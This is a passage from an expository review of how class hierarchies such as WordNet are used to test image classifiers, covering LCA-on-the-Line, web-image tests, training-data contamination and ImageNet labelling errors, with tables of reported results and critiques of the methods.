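Progress on these attribute-based tests has been modest. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a gain of one to two points over the simple method. Training with a hierarchy has also had limited success. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) found that it helped models reject photographs of unknown species that were distantly related to the known ones, but had little effect when the species were closely related.

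### Predicting accuracy on unfamiliar pictures

The third approach keeps the same classes and changes the style of the pictures. In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) asked whether the severity of a model's mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs predicts its accuracy on drawings, odd viewpoints and other unusual pictures. They reasoned that a network that recognises ostriches by their long legs and neck should sometimes mistake an ostrich for a flamingo, but should still recognise a drawing of an ostrich. If the network relies on the grass in the background instead, it should mistake an ostrich for a lion and fail on the drawing.

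Their distance gives all 1,000 classes the same probability and takes the difference in information content between the true class and the LCS. This reduces to

$$d(a,b)=\log_2 n,$$

where $n$ is the number of ImageNet-1K classes below the LCS. The number of levels no longer matters, but the choice of classes does. Mistaking a golden retriever for one of the other four retrievers costs $\log_2 5 = 2.3$, and mistaking it for a husky costs $\log_2 118 = 6.9$. The maximum is about 10, so a garbage truck can cost only about 3 more than a husky.

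Shi and colleagues tested 75 models, 36 trained on ImageNet's labels and 39 vision-language models such as CLIP. The table gives the absolute value of the correlation between each measure on ImageNet and accuracy on five other test sets.

| Test set | Contents | Plain accuracy | Severity, WordNet | Severity, learned hierarchies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | New photographs collected in the same way | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
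| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Severity is a much better predictor than plain accuracy on the last four sets, but plain accuracy is better on ImageNet-v2, which looks like ImageNet. For the last column, Shi and colleagues replaced WordNet with 75 hierarchies, each made by clustering one model's features, and averaged the results. Severity still predicted accuracy fairly well, so the finding doesn't depend on the details of WordNet. However, WordNet did better than even the best learned hierarchy on the four unusual sets.

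#### Two families of models

Plain accuracy fails here mainly because the 75 models form two groups. Vision-language models are often less accurate on ImageNet than models trained on its labels, but more accurate on unusual pictures. Shi and colleagues point out that ImageNet accuracy is a good predictor within each group. Any measure that puts the two groups in the right order will therefore do well over all 75 models, even if it ranks the models within a group poorly. There are also fewer than 75 independent models, since 30 of the 75 are versions of OpenCLIP.

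ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had misclassified, so similar networks do badly on it almost by design. This selection widens the difference between the groups.

Severity also has the defect described earlier, that extra mild mistakes improve it. The figures for two of the models show how much this could matter:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Severity | ObjectNet accuracy |
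|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 6.54 | 31.6% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 6.33 | 39.8% |

Per 100 images, CLIP makes 15.4 more mistakes than the ResNet, and the total distance of its mistakes is 92 higher. It would get the same severity if it made all of the ResNet's mistakes plus 15.4 new ones at an average distance of 6.0, so its better score doesn't prove that it avoids distant mistakes. Severity may still be a useful predictor, but the explanation in terms of better features needs other evidence.

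Shi and colleagues simulated a classification task with four invented classes. A model that used a feature matching the hierarchy was wrong on 33% of familiar examples and 32% of shifted ones, while a model that used another feature was wrong on 14% and 75%. But they had designed the first feature to survive the shift and the second to disappear, so the simulation only illustrates the idea. Real features that match the hierarchy can still fail under a shift. GoogLeNet's reliance on colour, for instance, kept its mistakes within the right branch of WordNet but made it fail on greyscale pictures.

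A training experiment gives more direct support. Shi and colleagues retrained the final layers of six networks with soft labels based on WordNet, then averaged the weights with those of layers trained in the usual way. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same or rose slightly. On ImageNet-R, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 42.5% for a ResNet-50 and by 1.0 to 1.9 points for the other five networks.

### Photographs straight from a web search

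The tests above all use image collections that somebody has checked. *Fine-Grained ImageNet Classification in the Wild* (Lymperaiou, Thomas and Stamou, 2023) instead uses unchecked results from Google Images. It uses WordNet to find narrower terms for "cat" that can be matched to ImageNet labels, then takes about 50 image results for each of nine terms and for "cat" itself.

Accuracy varied widely between terms. ConvNeXt, then a recent convolutional network, correctly classified 98% of the Persian cats, 60% of the tabbies and 27% of the tiger cats. Lymperaiou and colleagues also report accuracies of 20% or less for "angora cat" and "leopard cat" with nearly every network. This is probably because the only Angora in ImageNet-1K is a rabbit and its leopard is the big cat.

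Seven networks, including three DenseNets, got every image wrong. DenseNet-121 was the best network in the BREEDS comparison, and other networks recognised most of the same Siamese and Persian cats. An error in preparing the images for these seven seems much more likely than a real failure.

Lymperaiou and colleagues calculated the share of wrong answers that were siblings of the right class, meaning that both have the same parent in WordNet. These shares can mislead because there are so few images. EfficientNet's share for "cougar cat" is 100%, but it made only one mistake. The most striking error was classifying Egyptian cats as Mexican hairless dogs. It accounts for 11% of ResNet-50's mistakes on "Egyptian cat" and 27% of CLIP's, which is four images in each case. The two animals have similar ears and thin, nearly hairless bodies, so the error is easy to understand even though it crosses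 from cats to dogs. Other results for "Egyptian cat" were drawings or souvenirs, and "comic book" may be a reasonable answer for a drawing.

### Has the model already seen the "unseen" classes?

A test with unseen classes only works if the model hasn't been trained on them. Santurkar and colleagues trained their networks only on the seen classes. A network that starts from ordinary ImageNet weights would already have been trained on labelled images of every "unseen" class.

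Earlier training on the unknown classes has already affected the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Two of the networks that Vaze and colleagues compared, including a vision transformer, had first trained on the larger ImageNet, which contains those classes. The transformer did not follow the general relation between accuracy and the ability to reject unknowns, and Vaze and colleagues note that it had benefited from this exposure. For birds, cars and aircraft, they started from a network trained on pictures of places. Lang and colleagues went further and trained from scratch on a large collection of species photographs.

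In the other two tests, the models know the classes, and the pictures may be familiar too. Vision-language models are trained on captioned web images, which include many drawings and toys. Their advantage on ImageNet-Sketch may come from training on more sketches rather than from better features. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ImageNet may not be familiar data for CLIP, and use it only as a common reference point. Google results may also appear in the training data of any model trained on web data.

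All the results above are for models from 2024 or earlier, and they may not hold for the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026. Those models are trained on vast collections of web images, which outsiders usually can't search and which very likely include polar bears. A high score on BREEDS would then show that the model can classify polar bears as bears, which is a much weaker result than generalising from other bears, though a low score would still be informative. Retraining a model of that size without certain classes would be extremely expensive, so a more practical test might use products or newly described species that first appeared after the model's training cutoff.

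### How errors in the hierarchy affect each test

A misplaced class affects BREEDS most visibly, because the hierarchy determines which answers count as correct. Even after the manual editing, Entity-30 has "maillot", a swimsuit, among its training classes for "footwear" and "knee pad" among its test classes. A network that had correctly learned what footwear is would be marked wrong for not classifying knee pads as footwear. Knee pads make up a quarter of the test images for footwear, but less than 1% of the whole test.

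In the web-image test, one wrong synset can change a result completely. Nearly all the networks have a sibling share of zero for "tiger cat", although their common mistakes included "tabby" and "Egyptian cat", which have the same parent as "tiger cat" in the sense of a striped house cat. Lymperaiou and colleagues suggest that these classes are more distant relatives. The zeros would make sense if their program had looked up the other sense of "tiger cat", a South American wild cat.

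| Test | Effect of one misplaced class | Effect of uneven branches |
|---|---|---|
| BREEDS | Marks correct answers for that class as wrong | Mixes broad and narrow categories, unless someone evens out the levels |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark | Puts one class in a thousand in the wrong test | Can put whole branches in the wrong test |
| LCA-on-the-Line | Changes some distances, but equally for all models | Gives extra weight to branches with many classes, again for all models |
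| Web images | Can turn a sibling share of 100% into 0% | Makes sibling classes nearly identical in one branch and quite different in another |

Wrong labels are a separate problem, and their effect depends on how broad the categories are. *Bugs in the Data* found that 12.3% of ImageNet-1K's wildlife images don't show the class on the label. In the class "black-footed ferret", only 2 of 50 images are labelled correctly, and many of the others appear to show domestic ferrets. Entity-30 merges this class into "carnivore", which is correct for both animals, but a test that requires the exact species would count the same images as errors.

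Some labels are still wrong after classes are grouped into broad categories. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) reports Ragdolls, a breed of house cat, in the class "lynx". In Living-17, a network learns "domestic cat" from two classes, one of which is "tiger cat". Based on Kisel and colleagues' estimate of how many "tiger cat" images show tigers, roughly one in eight training images for "domestic cat" shows a tiger.
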